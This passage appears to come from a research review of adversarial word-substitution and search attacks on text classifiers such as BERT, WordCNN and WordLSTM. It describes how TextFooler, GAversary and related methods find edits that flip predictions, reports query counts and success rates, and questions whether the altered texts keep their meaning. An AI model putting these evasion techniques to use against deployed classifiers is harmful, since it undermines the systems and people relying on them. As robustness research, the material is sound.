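TextFooler removes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence changes, then replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms until its prediction changes. It tries a short list of promising edits, while a latent search finds its edits by decoding random points.

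*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* describes a recent attack of this kind, called GAversary. It keeps a population of altered texts, each starting with up to five changed words. To make a further change, it picks a word at random and uses up to four words on either side to find replacements that fit. It then chooses the replacement that moves the classifier's scores furthest toward a wrong answer. Texts closer to changing the classifier's answer are more likely to become parents, and each child takes a random mixture of two parents' edits. The search ends when a text changes the classifier's answer or after a fixed number of generations.

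The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.24% to 19.51%, overturning 77% of the correct predictions. The table gives this share for all the targets.

| Target and text | Correct predictions overturned | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, film reviews | 92% | 92 | 21% |
| WordLSTM, film reviews | 91% | 89 | 20% |
| BERT, film reviews | 77% | 133 | 21% |
| WordCNN, news | 38% | 204 | 13% |
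| WordLSTM, news | 32% | 205 | 13% |
| BERT, news | 23% | 218 | 12% |

Even the lowest estimate for the 2018 text searches, about 1,200 queries, is nine times the highest count here for film reviews and more than five times the highest for news. GAversary's counts are surprisingly low for the procedure as described. With a population of 20, the smaller of the two sizes the researchers give, testing five edits per text would take about 100 queries before the first generation. Either many searches end during that opening step, or the count must leave out some queries.

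An older attack, BAE, overturned 57% of BERT's correct predictions on film reviews, using 63 queries and changing 14% of the words. GAversary therefore succeeds more often partly because it changes more of each text.

The choice of search greatly affects how many queries an attack needs, even when the edits are similar. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), a genetic search needed at least 20 times as many queries as the proposed method, and a particle-swarm search at least 50 times as many. The proposed method used at least a third fewer queries than TextFooler, with a success rate less than two percentage points lower. The limit of 500 queries may be why the genetic attack did so poorly in the toolkit comparison.

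Most of these attacks use the classifier's scores, while the 2018 search needs only its predicted label. The word-swapping attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) also uses only the label, and it still succeeded more than 90% of the time on classification and entailment, so black-box access alone is no reason to prefer searching a latent space.

### Whether edited sentences keep their meaning

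An ordinary word-swapping attack only uses replacements whose vectors are close to the original word's. GAversary's search has no such constraint on the finished text, and nobody checked by hand whether its outputs kept the original meaning. An automatic similarity score averaged 0.83 to 0.88, but such scores miss some important changes. For example, the attacks sometimes replaced "Melbourne" with another Australian city, because city names occur in similar contexts.

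The edits can also read badly. In one review GAversary changed "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping", and it repeatedly replaced "the" with "per". Even a small edit can change the meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites work in which changing one character turned one word into another, and an image generator drew a different object.

*SSCAE* (2024) includes human ratings of word-swapping attacks on BERT. People correctly labeled 83.4% of the Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler and 84.7% of those altered by BERT-ATTACK. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated TextFooler's reviews 3.1 for meaningfulness and 3.2 for grammar, and BERT-ATTACK's 3.8 and 3.6. For entailment pairs altered by TextFooler, label accuracy was 74.2%, with ratings of 3.0 for meaningfulness and 3.1 for grammar. People also mislabel some unaltered texts, so the attacks didn't cause every labeling error.

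Word editing appears to preserve labels better than latent search. People judged the label still correct for about three quarters of TextFooler's entailment pairs, whereas 53.7% of the 2018 method's outputs passed Kariyappa and Dia's joint test of soundness and misclassification. The comparison is rough because the joint test is harder to pass and the target classifiers differed. Latent search has more room to do better on grammar, where TextFooler's sentences scored only about the middle of the scale.
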